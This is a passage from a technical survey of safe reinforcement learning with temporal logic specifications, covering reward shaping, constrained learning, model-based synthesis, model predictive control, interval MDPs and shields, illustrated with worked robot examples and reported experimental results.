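Both failures can happen at once. In *Directed Exploration in Reinforcement Learning from Linear Temporal Logic*, Bagatella, Krause and Martius (2024) put a simulated robot in a corridor one cell wide, with a goal 7, 9 or 11 cells away. Leaving the corridor violates the specification, and at least two of the robot's five actions lead out of it. A robot acting at random stays inside for 11 steps in at most 0.4% of runs, and most of those runs don't reach the goal by then. So nearly every early run violates the specification, and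 none of these violations changes the reward.

Bagatella and colleagues get more information out of the automaton. Their method assigns a probability to each move that the automaton permits, with equal probabilities at first, and calculates how much reward a run would then collect from each automaton state. Take F goal ∧ G ¬pit, with a reward of 1 for each step in "goal reached" and a discount factor of 0.99 that applies only there. The values are about 1.98 for "goal reached", 0.99 for "waiting" and 0 for "violated". For each move, the learner receives an extra reward based on potential-based shaping, the discounted value of the new state minus the value of the old one:

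- reaching the goal gives about +0.97
- falling into the pit gives −0.99
- continuing to wait gives 0.

With this extra reward, the first fall lowers an estimate. As training goes on, the method adjusts the probabilities to fit the moves it has observed.

On grids, this method learned faster than the alternatives when the robot had to explore a long way. On simulated robot arms and legged robots, the results were noisier, but the method was competitive on the simpler tasks and probably better on the harder ones. Bagatella and colleagues also recorded the share of training episodes that violated "never leave the corridor", which started high and generally fell as the returns rose. A comparison method that rewards rarely visited automaton states soon stopped leaving the corridor, but needed more training before it reached the goal reliably.

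The extra reward leaves the best policy unchanged only if that policy visits accepting states infinitely often. Bagatella and colleagues acknowledge that this condition can fail in a random environment whose automaton has a state like "violated", which is normally the case for a safety specification with unavoidable risk. With the values above, a learner would wait forever rather than make an attempt whose chance of success is below about 1%, even though waiting never succeeds. The method also doesn't help until the robot's movements change the automaton's state.

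Shah and colleagues also reward progress, but they choose which path to measure it along after each episode. Their program, CyclER, lists the shortest paths through the automaton to an accepting state and from one accepting state to the next. Each move on a path with n moves is worth 1/n, and CyclER uses the path that gives the episode the highest score. Suppose the robot has to visit a red, a green and a yellow region, and has reached red and green. A path with three separate visits gives it ⅔, and a path that requires it to be in green and yellow at once gives it ½, so CyclER uses the first. Repeating a move earns nothing until the robot has reached an accepting state.

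Shah and colleagues tested CyclER on tasks with a second, ordinary reward, such as bonus regions unrelated to the formula. In three simulated environments, CyclER's policies visited accepting states an average of 2.0, 1.8 and 2.6 times per run. Policies trained with LCER, an earlier method without progress rewards, averaged 0.0 visits in all three, and in the first and third they collected far more of the ordinary reward than CyclER's did (103 against 45, and 119 against 30). With the ordinary reward removed, LCER's policies averaged 0.8, 0.0 and 0.6 visits. The ordinary reward therefore explains part of LCER's failure, and the rarity of the formula's reward explains the rest.

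Rewards for progress can also teach the wrong behaviour. In an example by Kwon and colleagues, a robot has 25 steps to collect an orange and a blue flag without touching a yellow one. The first reward gives 1 for each flag collected. The second weights that reward by 0.9 and adds a small penalty for every step without progress. With a discount factor of 0.9, three policies have the following returns:

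| Policy | Reward for progress | With a penalty for no progress |
|---|---|---|
| Blue flag after 10 steps, never the orange one | 0.39 | −1.15 |
| Orange flag after 16 steps, blue flag after 20 | 0.34 | −1.33 |
| Straight to the yellow flag in 5 steps | 0 | −0.69 |

The reward for progress favours leaving the task unfinished. The version with a penalty favours violating the specification immediately, because touching the yellow flag ends the episode and so stops the penalties. Kwon and colleagues respond by changing the reward during training. If too few episodes succeed, the program increases the distance it assigns to the steps the learner has not mastered. In the example, the last flag then counts as 101 units of progress instead of 1. They show that a finite number of these updates leads to a policy that gets as far through the task as possible, but the robot may touch the yellow flag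 many times before then.

*Accelerated Learning with Linear Temporal Logic using Differentiable Simulation* (Bozkurt, Belta and Lin, 2025) uses simulators that can calculate how a small change in an action would change the outcome. This calculation normally doesn't help with an LTL reward, because each proposition is either true or false and a small change usually makes no difference. The paper replaces these true-or-false values with probabilities. For a car 1 metre short of its parking area, "parked" is true with probability 0.27, and for a car 5 metres short, with probability 0.007. The learner can then calculate which way to adjust its braking, although the signal is very weak far from the area's boundary.

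One test requires a cart to keep its speed below 10 metres per second, return to a central area infinitely often and move the tip of a pole to two heights in order. Two algorithms that use the simulator's derivatives reached returns above 0.8 within 20 million steps. SAC, a standard algorithm that does not use derivatives, learned nothing useful in any of its five runs of 100 million steps, and PPO failed in one of five runs. The derivative-based algorithms did much worse with true-or-false rewards, so the improvement depends on the softened propositions.

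The returns in these tests only approximate satisfaction probabilities. Bozkurt and colleagues prove a bound on the error from softening, but they count an error only when every proposition is wrong at the same moment, even though one wrong proposition can be enough. With two propositions, each correct with probability 0.99, and a discount factor of 0.99 in accepting states, the bound is about 0.01. But for "always safe", a robot that is always safe loses 1% of its probability at each step, and its softened return is about 0.63 instead of 1. They compared algorithms by their highest return and speed of learning, neither of which measures how often the cart broke the speed limit during training.

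### Limits on expected cost

Constrained reinforcement learning separates safety from the task. The designer assigns a cost to unsafe events, and the learner looks for the policy with the highest expected return among those whose expected cost stays within a limit. As Shah and colleagues note, such a limit restricts violations in expectation, not in each run. If each collision costs 1 and the limit is 0.1 per run, a policy may have one collision in 10% of its runs or ten collisions in 1% of them.

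For the robot with two routes, suppose a fall has a cost of 1 and the limit on expected cost is 0.05. With a reward of 1 at the goal and a discount factor of 0.95, the fast route has the higher return, so the best permitted policy picks a route at random at the start and takes the fast one half the time, for an expected cost of exactly 0.05. In the runs where it takes the fast route, the robot is in as much danger as it was without the limit. A limit of 0 would rule out the fast route, but no policy can meet that limit where every policy carries some risk.

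The limit also applies to the policy the learner is trying to find, but the learner discovers costs by incurring them during training. A common method subtracts λ times the cost from the reward and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. In the two-route example, the fast route remains the better choice until λ passes 3.68. If λ starts at 0, the limit is 0 and each fall raises λ by 0.1, the robot falls 37 times before it changes routes. Larger increases would reduce the number of falls, but the robot would still fall at least once.

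Shah and colleagues use a similar weight λ to combine the formula with the ordinary reward. They prove that the formula takes priority if λ is above

(R_max − R_min) / (ε(1 − γ)),

where R_max and R_min are the highest and lowest ordinary rewards and ε is the gap between the best policies for the formula and all others. With rewards between 0 and 1, γ = 0.99 and a gap of 0.05, λ has to be above 2,000. Since the gap is usually unknown, they find λ by trial. In one environment, the policy trained with λ = 100 never reached an accepting state, while λ = 300 gave 2.0 visits per run. On a physical robot, each value tried would mean another round of exploration.

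It also matters whether the designer puts a hazard into the formula or into the reward. In 2019, Ray, Achiam and Amodei released Safety Gym, a set of simulated robot tasks for studying safe exploration. Shah and colleagues used environments from a later suite, Safety-Gymnasium. In one of them, the formula required the robot to keep visiting four regions but did not mention hazardous areas, which only reduced the ordinary reward. CyclER was the only method whose policy satisfied the formula, but it also lost by far the most reward, 27.8 per run compared with at most 4.0 for the others.

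Some algorithms guarantee that the learner keeps to constraints it does not know at the start. Plaut and colleagues discuss two, from 2021 and 2024, and list their assumptions: the learner already has a policy that satisfies the constraints by some margin, someone resets it periodically, and it can observe the safety costs. The safe policy matters most, because the learner can start from it and make changes small enough to stay within that margin, but a robot in front of the two doors has no such policy.

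### Training in a simulator

A designer can let a simulated robot fall a million times without hurting anyone, then install only the finished policy on the real robot. Bagatella, Shah, Bozkurt and their colleagues ran all the experiments described above in simulation. Li and colleagues did something similar with a real robot by removing the toaster during training.

Training in a simulator works to the extent that the simulator contains the same dangers as the real environment. Suppose the floor of the fast route is slippery, but the simulator treats it as dry and gives falling into the pit a probability of 0. The learner never falls in training, chooses the fast route, and then falls in one real run out of ten. Longer training in the same simulator would not reveal the mistake. Even a tiny omitted risk per step can make a fall likely if the robot operates for long enough. The designer can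 vary the friction between training runs, but this method helps only with properties that someone thought to vary.

Bozkurt and colleagues acknowledge that their method's performance depends on the quality of the simulator. Plaut and colleagues go further and argue that a sufficiently general system will inevitably encounter real-world situations that its training did not include, and that learned systems often behave unpredictably in them. How much this matters depends on the application. A robot in a closed warehouse encounters fewer unexpected situations than a car in city traffic, and a designer can measure many of the warehouse's properties in advance.

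Safety also depends on whether the robot keeps learning after it leaves the simulator. If the designer freezes the policy, the robot stops taking random actions but keeps any mistakes the simulator caused. If the robot continues to learn so that it can correct them, it has to explore in the real building, where it may have to fall on the slippery route to find out that the simulator was wrong.

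## Computing a policy from a model instead of exploring

A robot that explores may have to fall into a pit to learn where the pit is. Given the transition probabilities, a program can compute, before the robot moves, the policy most likely to satisfy the specification, so the robot doesn't need reinforcement learning at all.

### From the product to a policy

Ding, Smith and colleagues (2011), in *LTL Control in Uncertain Environments with Probabilistic Satisfaction Guarantees*, describe the calculation for any LTL formula. Like the reward-based methods, it begins with the product MDP. The program then works as follows:

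1. It finds the accepting end components, the sets of product states in which a run can stay forever and satisfy the formula.
2. For every other state, it computes the highest probability of reaching one of these sets. From the starting state, this equals the highest satisfaction probability.
3. It returns a policy that achieves this probability. Once the run is inside an accepting end component, the policy takes the permitted actions in rotation, so the run keeps visiting every state of the component.

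For the robot with two routes, the only accepting end component is the pair (goal, goal reached), and no policy can reach it from the pit. Let x be the highest probability of reaching it from the start. This x has to be at least as high as the probability that each action leads to:

- Fast route: x ≥ 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0, so x ≥ 0.9.
- Slow route: x ≥ 0.05 × 1 + 0.95x, which simplifies to x ≥ 1.

The smallest x that meets both conditions is 1, and the slow route achieves it. A larger MDP has one unknown for each state and one condition for each state-action pair. A linear programming solver finds the smallest values that meet all the conditions.

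The calculation needs no discount factor. If the slow route's chance of arriving is only 0.0005 per step, its condition becomes x ≥ 0.0005 + 0.9995x, which still gives x ≥ 1. A learner with a discounted reward needed γ above 0.99994 to choose correctly in that case. The calculation also gives the right answer for the robot at the edge of a pit. Crossing the plank gives x ≥ 0.9, and staying gives x ≥ 0.999x, which holds for any x ≥ 0. The smallest x that meets both conditions is 0.9, the value from crossing, so the robot should cross.

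The same step can be written with rewards. *Optimal control in Markov decision processes via distributed optimization* (2015) merges the accepting states into a single sink and uses a discount factor of 1, so the expected reward equals the probability of reaching the sink. The linear program minimizes the values, so states in a loop that never leads to a reward get a value of 0. This avoids the false estimates that can arise in Q-learning without discounting.

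Ding and colleagues' third step has a gap because it allows any action outside the accepting components for which the condition holds with equality. If the two-route robot could also stand still, that action would give x = x, which holds at x = 1, but a robot that keeps standing still never reaches the goal. The program therefore has to pick an action that gives equality and also has some chance of bringing the run closer to an accepting component.

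In Ding and colleagues' example, a robot collects a surveillance task in one region, must observe an event in one of two others, and then returns for the next task. In one of those two regions, the event occurs on 80% of visits. The MDP has 15 states and the automaton 52, so the product has 780. A laptop took about 7 seconds to find a policy that satisfies the specification with probability 1. The nursery task, which had a product of similar size, took up to 100 million steps of Q-learning. But the 7 seconds do not include obtaining the transition probabilities. They chose these arbitrarily and suggest that in practice experiments or accurate simulations could provide them.

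### Signal temporal logic as an optimisation problem

STL formulas usually concern continuous quantities, so there is no finite product to analyse. Raman, Donzé and colleagues (2017), in *Model Predictive Control for Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, instead turn the formula into constraints on a plan. The unknowns are the actions over the next N steps, and the model provides constraints that connect each action to the next state. For each inequality in the formula and each time step, the program adds a binary variable z that must be 1 if the inequality holds and 0 if it does not. Two linear constraints enforce this, where m is the margin, M is a very large number and ε a very small one:

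m ≤ Mz − ε

−m ≤ M(1 − z) − ε

If the robot is 2 metres further from an obstacle than it needs to be, m is 2 and the first constraint rules out z = 0. If it is half a metre too close, m is −0.5 and the second constraint rules out z = 1.

Further constraints combine these variables. The variable for "always" can be 1 only if the variables for all steps in the interval are 1, while "eventually" needs only one of them to be 1. A final constraint sets the variable for the whole formula to 1. A solver then searches for the plan that meets all the constraints and minimizes the objective function. In a second version, the constraints calculate the robustness, so the solver can also search for the plan with the largest margin by which it satisfies the formula.

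These problems are mixed-integer linear programs, which are NP-hard in general. Raman and colleagues identify an easier case. If the formula uses only "and" and "always" with linear inequalities, and the rest of the problem is convex, the solver does not need binary variables. Keeping a robot inside a rectangular room is an example. If the room has a pillar in the middle, the robot has to be to the left of it, to the right, in front or behind, and each "or" requires binary variables.

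Raman and colleagues compared the two versions on four short formulas. The solver took at most 0.14 seconds on three of them in either version. The fourth, which contains an "eventually" inside another "eventually", took 0.22 seconds in the true-or-false version and 238.6 seconds in the robustness version. The model in this test had no dynamics, so the difference comes entirely from the formula.

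### Planning again at every step

A plan computed once does not react to disturbances. In model predictive control, the program plans the next H steps, the robot takes only the first action, and the program observes the new state and plans again. Raman and colleagues require H to cover at least the time needed to evaluate the formula, which is 10 + 6 = 16 time units for G[0,10] F[1,6] a.

They prove that the run satisfies a formula that must hold forever, such as "always φ" with a short φ, if the solver finds a plan at every step. Their proof assumes that the program predicts all disturbances within the planning horizon exactly. It also does not show that a plan will always exist, and a short horizon can lead the robot into a state where there is none.

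Suppose a car is 9 metres from a wall, moves 4 metres per step, and can change its speed by at most 1 metre per step at each step. It must never hit the wall, but it should make progress. A program that plans two steps ahead keeps the speed at 4, because the car will still be 1 metre from the wall after two steps. But after the first step the wall is 5 metres away and stopping takes at least 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 metres, so the car can no longer avoid hitting it. A program that plans four steps ahead brakes immediately.

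Making H long enough to cover the formula does not prevent this crash, because checking "the car is in front of the wall" requires no look-ahead. The horizon needed to avoid the crash depends on the car's brakes. A common remedy is to require every plan to end in a state from which the car can stay safe, such as standing still.

Bozkurt and colleagues name the trade-off in horizon length as a main problem of predictive control for STL, because short horizons can give short-sighted plans and long ones take a lot of computation. According to *Robust Temporal Logic Model Predictive Control* (2015), real-time use is possible only for small systems, because the computation required grows exponentially with the number of integer variables.

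Solvers have improved since then, but long horizons are still difficult. Smith and Leahy (2026), in *Satisfiability Modulo Theories for Robust Synthesis of Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, tested three solvers on 720 random problems in which teams of robots move between regions and must be in certain places at certain times. The commercial solver Gurobi and the open-source solver SCIP received the problems as mixed-integer programs. Z3, which works directly on logical formulas, received a different encoding.

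| Solver | Found a plan | Proved that no plan exists | Ran out of time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gurobi | 154 | 541 | 25 |
| Z3 | 138 | 541 | 41 |
| SCIP | 102 | 369 | 249 |

Z3 was 50% to 96% faster than SCIP. Gurobi was generally faster than Z3, although the gap narrowed for long horizons and small teams. When Smith and Leahy blocked a connection that the plan used, Z3 usually found a new plan in less than half the original time. Most of the problems had no solution, so the test measured the solvers' ability to prove a task impossible more than their ability to find a plan. Gurobi solved 16 more problems than Z3, and all 16 had a solution. The robots also moved exactly as planned, so the test did not cover models with transition probabilities.

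### Learning the model first

If there is no model, a program can fit one to data and then plan with it. Kapoor, Balakrishnan and Deshmukh (2020), in *Model-based Reinforcement Learning from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications*, do this without a hand-written reward:

1. In a simulator, the program takes random actions, with all actions equally likely, and records each state, action and next state.
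2. It trains a neural network to predict the change in the state.
3. At every step, it generates many sequences of actions, uses the network to predict where each would lead, and calculates the robustness of each prediction. An evolutionary search algorithm called CMA-ES uses the best sequences to generate better ones.
4. It carries out the first action of the best sequence and plans again.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks. In one, the formula required a cart to stay within 0.1 of the centre and keep a pole within 12 degrees of vertical. The program planned 10 steps ahead and balanced the pole for the full 200 steps in every reported run. The other four results are averages over 30 runs:

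| Task | Formula | Recorded runs | Steps planned ahead | Average robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a car up a hill | F (position > 0.4) | 2,000 | 50 | 0.047 |
| Move a robot arm to a target | F (within 0.1 in each direction) | 2,000 | 10 | 0.067 |
| Follow a car that drives erratically | F G (15 < gap < 50) | 400 | 2 | 7.7 |
| Park in a given space | F (within 0.02 in each direction) | 400 | 5 | 0.017 |

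The robot arm reached its target in every run. For the hill task, Kapoor and colleagues also calculated the environment's usual reward, which the program had not used. They write that this reward reached 90, the threshold for solving the task, but the average they report is 89.06. The hill task needs the longest horizon because the car is too weak to drive straight up and must first back away to gain speed. With a short horizon, backing away only lowers the robustness.

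These results are evidence that a program can reach goals by planning with a learned model and an STL formula. They are weaker evidence about safety, because only the cart has a requirement that applies from the first step. In the car-following task, "eventually always" permits any gap at the start, even a collision, if the gap later stays between 15 and 50. On a finite prediction, the robustness of this formula is the margin at the last step. With a horizon of two steps, the program tries to bring the gap two steps later as close as possible to the midpoint, 32.5, regardless of the gap in between.

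The network predicts a single next state for each action, which can hide a risk. Suppose the goal is at position 10 and the pit is at position 0. The fast route leads to the goal in 90% of runs and to the pit in the other 10%, so the prediction with the smallest squared error is the average, 9. If the goal region begins at 8, the program predicts that the fast route always succeeds. Kapoor and colleagues suggest that predicting the average is enough in their environments because the noise does not change over time. The noise on the fast route does not change over time either, so this condition is not enough in general.

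The method chooses actions for a formula without trial and error, and a new formula requires no new data. But collecting the initial data still involves exploration, and nothing stops the random actions from violating the specification. Kapoor and colleagues found that random actions worked as well as or better than more selective exploration. In a simulator this only uses computing time, but 400 runs of random driving behind another vehicle would be unacceptable with a real car.

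The method also has no proof that the resulting behaviour satisfies the formula. For finite MDPs, *Probably Approximately Correct MDP Learning and Control With Temporal Logic Constraints* (Fu and Topcu) does give a guarantee for planning with a learned model, if the user already knows which transitions are possible. The number of samples needed grows only polynomially with the size of the MDP.

### How a small error in the model grows

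A policy computed from a model has the calculated satisfaction probability in the model. In the real system, a very small error in one transition probability can make a large difference over a long run. Suppose a robot patrols a ledge and must never fall. The table gives the probability that it is still on the ledge for three values of the risk per step:

| Length of the run | No risk | 0.0001 per step | 0.001 per step |
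|---|---|---|---|
| 100 steps | 1 | 0.99 | 0.90 |
| 1,000 steps | 1 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| 10,000 steps | 1 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| Forever | 1 | 0 | 0 |

If a model gives the risk of violating the specification as 0.0001 per step and the true risk is 0.001, the error is less than a thousandth. But over 1,000 steps, the true probability of satisfying the specification is about 0.37, while the probability computed from the model is about 0.90. Over an infinite run, any constant risk above zero makes this probability zero, so it matters only whether the model includes the risk at all.

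The computed policy can be the best one even if its calculated probability is wrong. If each step on the slow route actually has a 0.001 chance of ending in the pit, the slow route succeeds with probability 0.05/(0.05 + 0.001), or about 0.98. This is lower than the calculated 1 but still higher than the fast route's 0.9.

### A bound for every model in a set

An interval MDP gives a lower and an upper limit for each transition probability instead of a single value, so it represents a set of MDPs. *Robust Control of Uncertain Markov Decision Processes with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Wolff, Topcu and Murray, 2011) shows how to compute a policy that maximises the probability of satisfying the specification in the worst MDP of the set. The calculation takes longer than it does for a single MDP, by a factor that grows only with the logarithm of the required precision. According to *Temporal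 Logic Control of Nonlinear Stochastic Systems with Online Performance Optimization* (2026), the model checkers PRISM and Storm include an algorithm for this calculation.

Suppose each step on the slow route reaches the goal with probability between 0.04 and 0.06 and ends in the pit with probability between 0 and 0.002. The fast route ends in the pit with probability between 0.05 and 0.15. In the worst case, the slow route succeeds with probability 0.04/(0.04 + 0.002), or about 0.95, and the fast route with probability 0.85. The program therefore chooses the slow route, which satisfies the specification with probability at least 0.95 in every MDP in the set.

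If the designer is less sure about the slow route and sets the upper limit for the pit at 0.01, the slow route's worst case drops to 0.8 and the program chooses the fast route. The slow route may be safe, but the program can guarantee only 0.85. A wide interval can therefore lead to a worse policy, even though the guarantee remains correct.

### Intervals from data

*Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* (2026) describes the standard way to bound a model's transition probabilities, which is to count how often each action led to each next state and use the counts to calculate a confidence interval for each probability. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the true probabilities lie inside their intervals, and a policy's worst-case value over the intervals is then a lower bound on its true value. For an untried action, each interval runs from 0 to 1.

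Suppose 5% of the recorded steps on the slow route reached the goal and none ended in the pit. With 95% confidence, the lower bound on the slow route's satisfaction probability is:

| Recorded steps | Chance of arriving is at least | Chance of falling is at most | Satisfaction probability is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0037 | 0.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.046 | 0.00037 | 0.99 |
| 100,000 | 0.049 | 0.000037 | 0.999 |

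The robot can get this bound without trying the fast route. Unlike the optimistic learner of Perez and colleagues, the program avoids an untried route because its worst-case value is 0. But someone has to collect data on the slow route, which at first means exploring it. If the robot has tried neither route, both have a worst-case value of 0, so the program can't rank them.

More data does not help in the same way when the robot has to stay safe forever. After any number of steps on the ledge without a fall, the upper limit on the probability of falling at each step is still above 0, so the worst-case probability of never falling is 0. Someone has to know, apart from the data, whether a fall is possible. *Automata-Theoretic Verification of Interval Markov Decision Processes* (Bahmani, Paul and colleagues, 2026) calls an interval MDP stable if every transition has either an upper limit of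 0 or a lower limit above 0. All the MDPs in the set then have the same possible transitions, and verifying any LTL formula reduces to analysing ordinary MDPs. *Robust Parameter Learning for Uncertain MDPs* notes that a user who knows which transitions are possible can replace a lower limit of 0 with a very small positive number.

For continuous systems, the program first divides the space into regions and treats each region as a state. The intervals must then also cover the differences between starting points within a region. *Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2022) uses such intervals for systems with uncertain parameters that must reach a goal within a fixed number of steps without leaving a safe area. *Data-Driven Abstraction and Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Dynamics* (2025) builds them from data when the equations of motion are unknown. Its guarantee contains two probabilities.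 For example, the policy might be guaranteed to satisfy the formula in at least 95% of runs, with at most a 1% chance that the guarantee is false because the data were unrepresentative.

For STL, *pacSTL* (2025) calculates a range of robustness values from a set of states that the system will probably reach. The robustness in a new situation is at least as likely to lie in this range as the situation is to lie in the set. If the whole range is positive, the probability that the situation lies in the set is also a lower bound on the probability of satisfying the formula.

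Dividing space into regions can make the bounds too pessimistic. Suppose two neighbouring regions both belong to the pit, and a gust of wind blows the robot into one or the other with a total probability of 0.1. Either region could account for all of that probability, so each gets an interval from 0 to 0.1. If the intervals are treated separately, the worst case is a total of 0.2, even though the true total is 0.1. *Beyond Interval MDPs* (2025) reduces this error by setting limits for groups of regions, so the total for the pit stays at 0.1.

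All these bounds, like test results for a finished policy, apply only while the system behaves as it did during data collection.

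## Shields that block unsafe actions during learning

To compute a whole policy in advance, a program needs a model of everything that affects the task. Designers often have only a partial model. They may know which movements could end in the pit, but not how often the robot's wheels slip or how much energy each route takes. To build a shield, a program uses the specification and this partial model to compute which actions are safe in each state. The learner then explores using only those actions. Computing the shield requires no trial and error, but the learner still uses reinforcement learning to choose among the safe actions, with a reward that comes from a formula or a person.

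### The safe set

For a safety specification, the program works as follows:

1. It starts with the set of all states that do not violate the specification.
2. It removes every state in which each action might lead outside the set.
3. It repeats step 2 until nothing changes.
4. In each remaining state, it allows only the actions whose possible next states all belong to the set.

If the specification depends on the history, the program applies the same steps to the product MDP.

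Suppose a robot moves between a dock, a hall, a ramp and a ledge, and must never enter the pit below the ledge. It has two actions, and the ramp and the ledge are slippery:

| State | "Forward" may lead to | "Back" may lead to |
|---|---|---|
| Dock | hall | dock |
| Hall | ramp | dock |
| Ramp | ledge | ramp or ledge |
| Ledge | pit | ledge or pit |
| Pit | pit | pit |

The starting set contains every state except the pit. In the first round, the program removes the ledge, because both actions there might lead to the pit. In the second round, it removes the ramp, because both actions there might lead to the ledge, though neither leads directly to the pit. A robot on the ramp can never get back to the hall, so it ends up in the pit with probability 1 whatever it does. The hall stays in the set because "back" leads to the dock. The third round changes nothing, so the final set contains the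 dock and the hall, and the shield blocks "forward" in the hall.

No run violates the specification, during or after training, if the model contains every transition that can occur, the start state is in the final set, and the shield is always active. This is because the run starts inside the set, every permitted action keeps it there, every state in the set has at least one permitted action, and no state in the set violates the specification. The guarantee doesn't depend on how the learner chooses actions, so it holds even for one that acts at random. It also holds for runs of any length, which no number of samples could establish for G ¬pit without further knowledge.

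The program also needs a list of possible transitions, but not their probabilities. The shield is the same whether the robot slides off the ramp half the time or once in a million attempts. An extra transition can only make the shield stricter, but a missing one can make it unsafe. If a robot faces two identical doors and one hides a pit, the shield can't help unless the dangerous door is marked in the model.

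For the robot with two routes, the shield blocks the fast route, which a learner with a discount factor of 0.95 would otherwise choose. The robot can only take the slow route, so it satisfies F goal ∧ G ¬pit with probability 1. The shield enforces only G ¬pit. If the robot could also stand still, the shield would allow it to do so forever, and only the reward would encourage it to reach the goal.

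### Computing the permitted strategies first

Wen, Ehlers and Topcu (2015), in *Correct-by-synthesis reinforcement learning with temporal logic constraints*, separated correctness from performance. They treat the environment as an opponent that may do anything the model permits. A program first computes a permissive strategy, which may allow several actions at each step but satisfies the formula whichever of them the learner takes and whatever the opponent does. The learner then searches for the permitted strategy with the highest worst-case reward, using maximin-Q, a version of Q-learning that assumes the opponent will make the most damaging move.

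In their first test, two robots take turns moving on a grid. The controlled robot must never collide with the other one. It receives a reward for standing diagonally next to the other robot, but it can discover this only by learning. On a 4 × 4 grid, the learned values converged to 10, 9, 8.1 and 7.29. With a discount factor of 0.9, these are the highest possible values when the robot needs 0, 1, 2 or 3 steps to get into position, so the learned strategy was optimal. Computing the rules and learning took about 4 seconds in total on a 3 × 3 grid and 18 minutes on a 10 × 10 grid.

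For a safety formula, one set of rules can permit every strategy that is certain to satisfy it. This does not work for "infinitely often". A robot that must keep returning to a cell may put off its next visit for any finite number of steps, but not forever, so rules with a finite memory have to impose some deadline and thereby exclude strategies that satisfy the formula but visit less often. Wen and colleagues measured the cost of such deadlines by adding a requirement to visit one of two cells infinitely often. A counter records the number of moves since the last visit and must stay below a limit:

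| Limit on the counter | Highest discounted reward | Learning time |
|---|---|---|
| No counter, rules without memory | 5.74 | 10 s |
| 4 | 8.09 | 10 s |
| 10 | 9.46 | 42 s |
| 20 | 9.86 | 276 s |

Looser deadlines bring the reward close to its maximum of 10 but take longer to learn with.

### Shields in experiments

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) introduced the word "shield" for such a component in reinforcement learning. The shield either gives the learner a list of safe actions before each choice or checks the learner's choice and replaces it if it is unsafe. When the shield replaces an action, the designer can punish the learner for the unsafe choice or give the learner the reward the replacement earned. In both cases the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training.

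One example is a 100-litre water tank that must never run dry or overflow. The inflow is between 1 and 2 litres per second when the valve is open, the outflow is between 0 and 1, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield forbids opening the valve above 93 litres because, at 94 litres, three seconds of full inflow would bring the level to 100, which the formula rules out. The learner must save energy without being told how the heater's consumption depends on the water level. Computing the shield covered 602 states and took less than a second.

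Alshiekh and colleagues also tested shields on robots in two grids, a simulated car, and a submarine in the Atari game Seaquest. The shields for the grids and the car took at most 2 seconds to compute. The car had to drive around a block without hitting a wall. Its position was almost continuous, but the shield only needed to know which sides of the car were within 60 pixels of a wall. The car never crashed with the shield on, but without it the car was still crashing at the end of training. In Seaquest, the shield prevented all violations of two rules about when to surface and left the score unchanged. Shielded learners usually learned faster than unshielded ones, partly because a learner can update its estimates for several actions each time the shield corrects it.

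Convergence results for ordinary MDPs still apply with a shield, because the environment and the shield together form another MDP, provided that the learner observes the shield's state and the shield chooses replacement actions by a fixed rule. Q-learning then has to try only the permitted actions infinitely often, so this requirement no longer forces the robot into the pit.

The grid shields were built from exact models, so those tests do not show what happens when the model is missing a transition. By construction, if the system does something the model rules out, the shield treats the specification as satisfied and permits every action from then on. A designer could instead stop the robot at that point.

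### Accepting some risk

Suppose that each step on the slow route ends in the pit with probability 0.000001. Both of the robot's actions might then lead to the pit, so the program removes the start state and no safe action remains. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare risks. For each action, a model checker computes the lowest probability of ever violating the specification after taking it. A δ-shield permits the action if

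δ × (its risk) ≤ (the risk of the safest action),

where δ is between 0 and 1. With δ = 1, it permits only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it permits everything. In the example, the slow route has a risk of about 0.00002 and the fast route 0.1, so a shield with δ = 0.5 permits only the slow route. This comparison requires the transition probabilities, which the safe-set algorithm does not. Jansen and colleagues estimate them by observing how the other agents move. In the game Pac-Man and in a warehouse with service robots, shielded learners needed orders of magnitude fewer episodes.

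However, a δ-shield does not limit the risk of a whole run. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the last step of a run fails with probability 0.1, and a risky action at either of two earlier steps also fails with probability 0.1. Suppose the limit for the run is 0.2. Taking one risky action raises the total risk to 0.19, which is within the limit, but taking both raises it to 0.271. A shield with δ = 0.5 permits both because at each step it compares a risk of 0.19 with the risky action to 0.1 without it, and ignores earlier risks.

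A shield with memory could permit the second risky action only if the first action was safe. But Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an MDP in which no shield can enforce the limit without interfering with some safe policy. In their proof, the limit is 0.5, and a coin toss sends the robot into the left or the right room. Each room has one harmless action and one that leads straight to the pit. A policy that takes the dangerous action in only one room has a risk of 0.5, which is acceptable, but a policy that takes it in both rooms always leads to the pit. When the robot chooses the dangerous action in the left room, the shield cannot observe what the policy would have done in the right room. To enforce the limit, it must therefore block the action in at least one room, which interferes with the acceptable policy that takes the action only in that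 room.

Heck and colleagues settle for shields that cannot permit any more policies without exceeding the limit. Their online version at first permits only the safest actions. After each episode, it adds choices that the learner proposed, provided that the worst policy it would then permit stays within the limit. Adding them during the episode would be unsafe. In the coin-toss example, if the shield added them during the episode, it would permit the dangerous action in whichever room the robot entered, and the robot would always fall.

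They compared this online shield with the safe-set shield and with a δ-shield that limits the difference in risk instead of the ratio. Each entry gives the risk per run and, after the slash, the share of the learner's choices that the shield permitted:

| Task | Limit | Risk without a shield | Safe-set shield | δ-shield | Online shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power management | 0.05 | 0.479 | 0 / 77% | 0.479 / 100% | 0.047 / 84% |
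| Drone delivery | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0 / 21% | 0.240 / 100% | 0.160 / 54% |
| Drone delivery, larger map | 0.2 | 0.912 | 0 / 16% | 0.139 / 92% | 0.197 / 73% |

The δ-shield violated the limit in two of these tasks and performed best in the third, but a user could not have known in advance which would happen. The online shield stayed within every limit, as the proof guarantees, and was more permissive than the safe-set shield.

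A limit on the probability of a violation in each run still allows many violations during training. With a limit of 0.05, a learner that reaches the limit in every run violates the specification in about 50 of 1,000 runs. Such a shield suits tasks where failures are tolerable at a known rate, but not training a robot that a single fall would destroy.

### Shields from data and for continuous states

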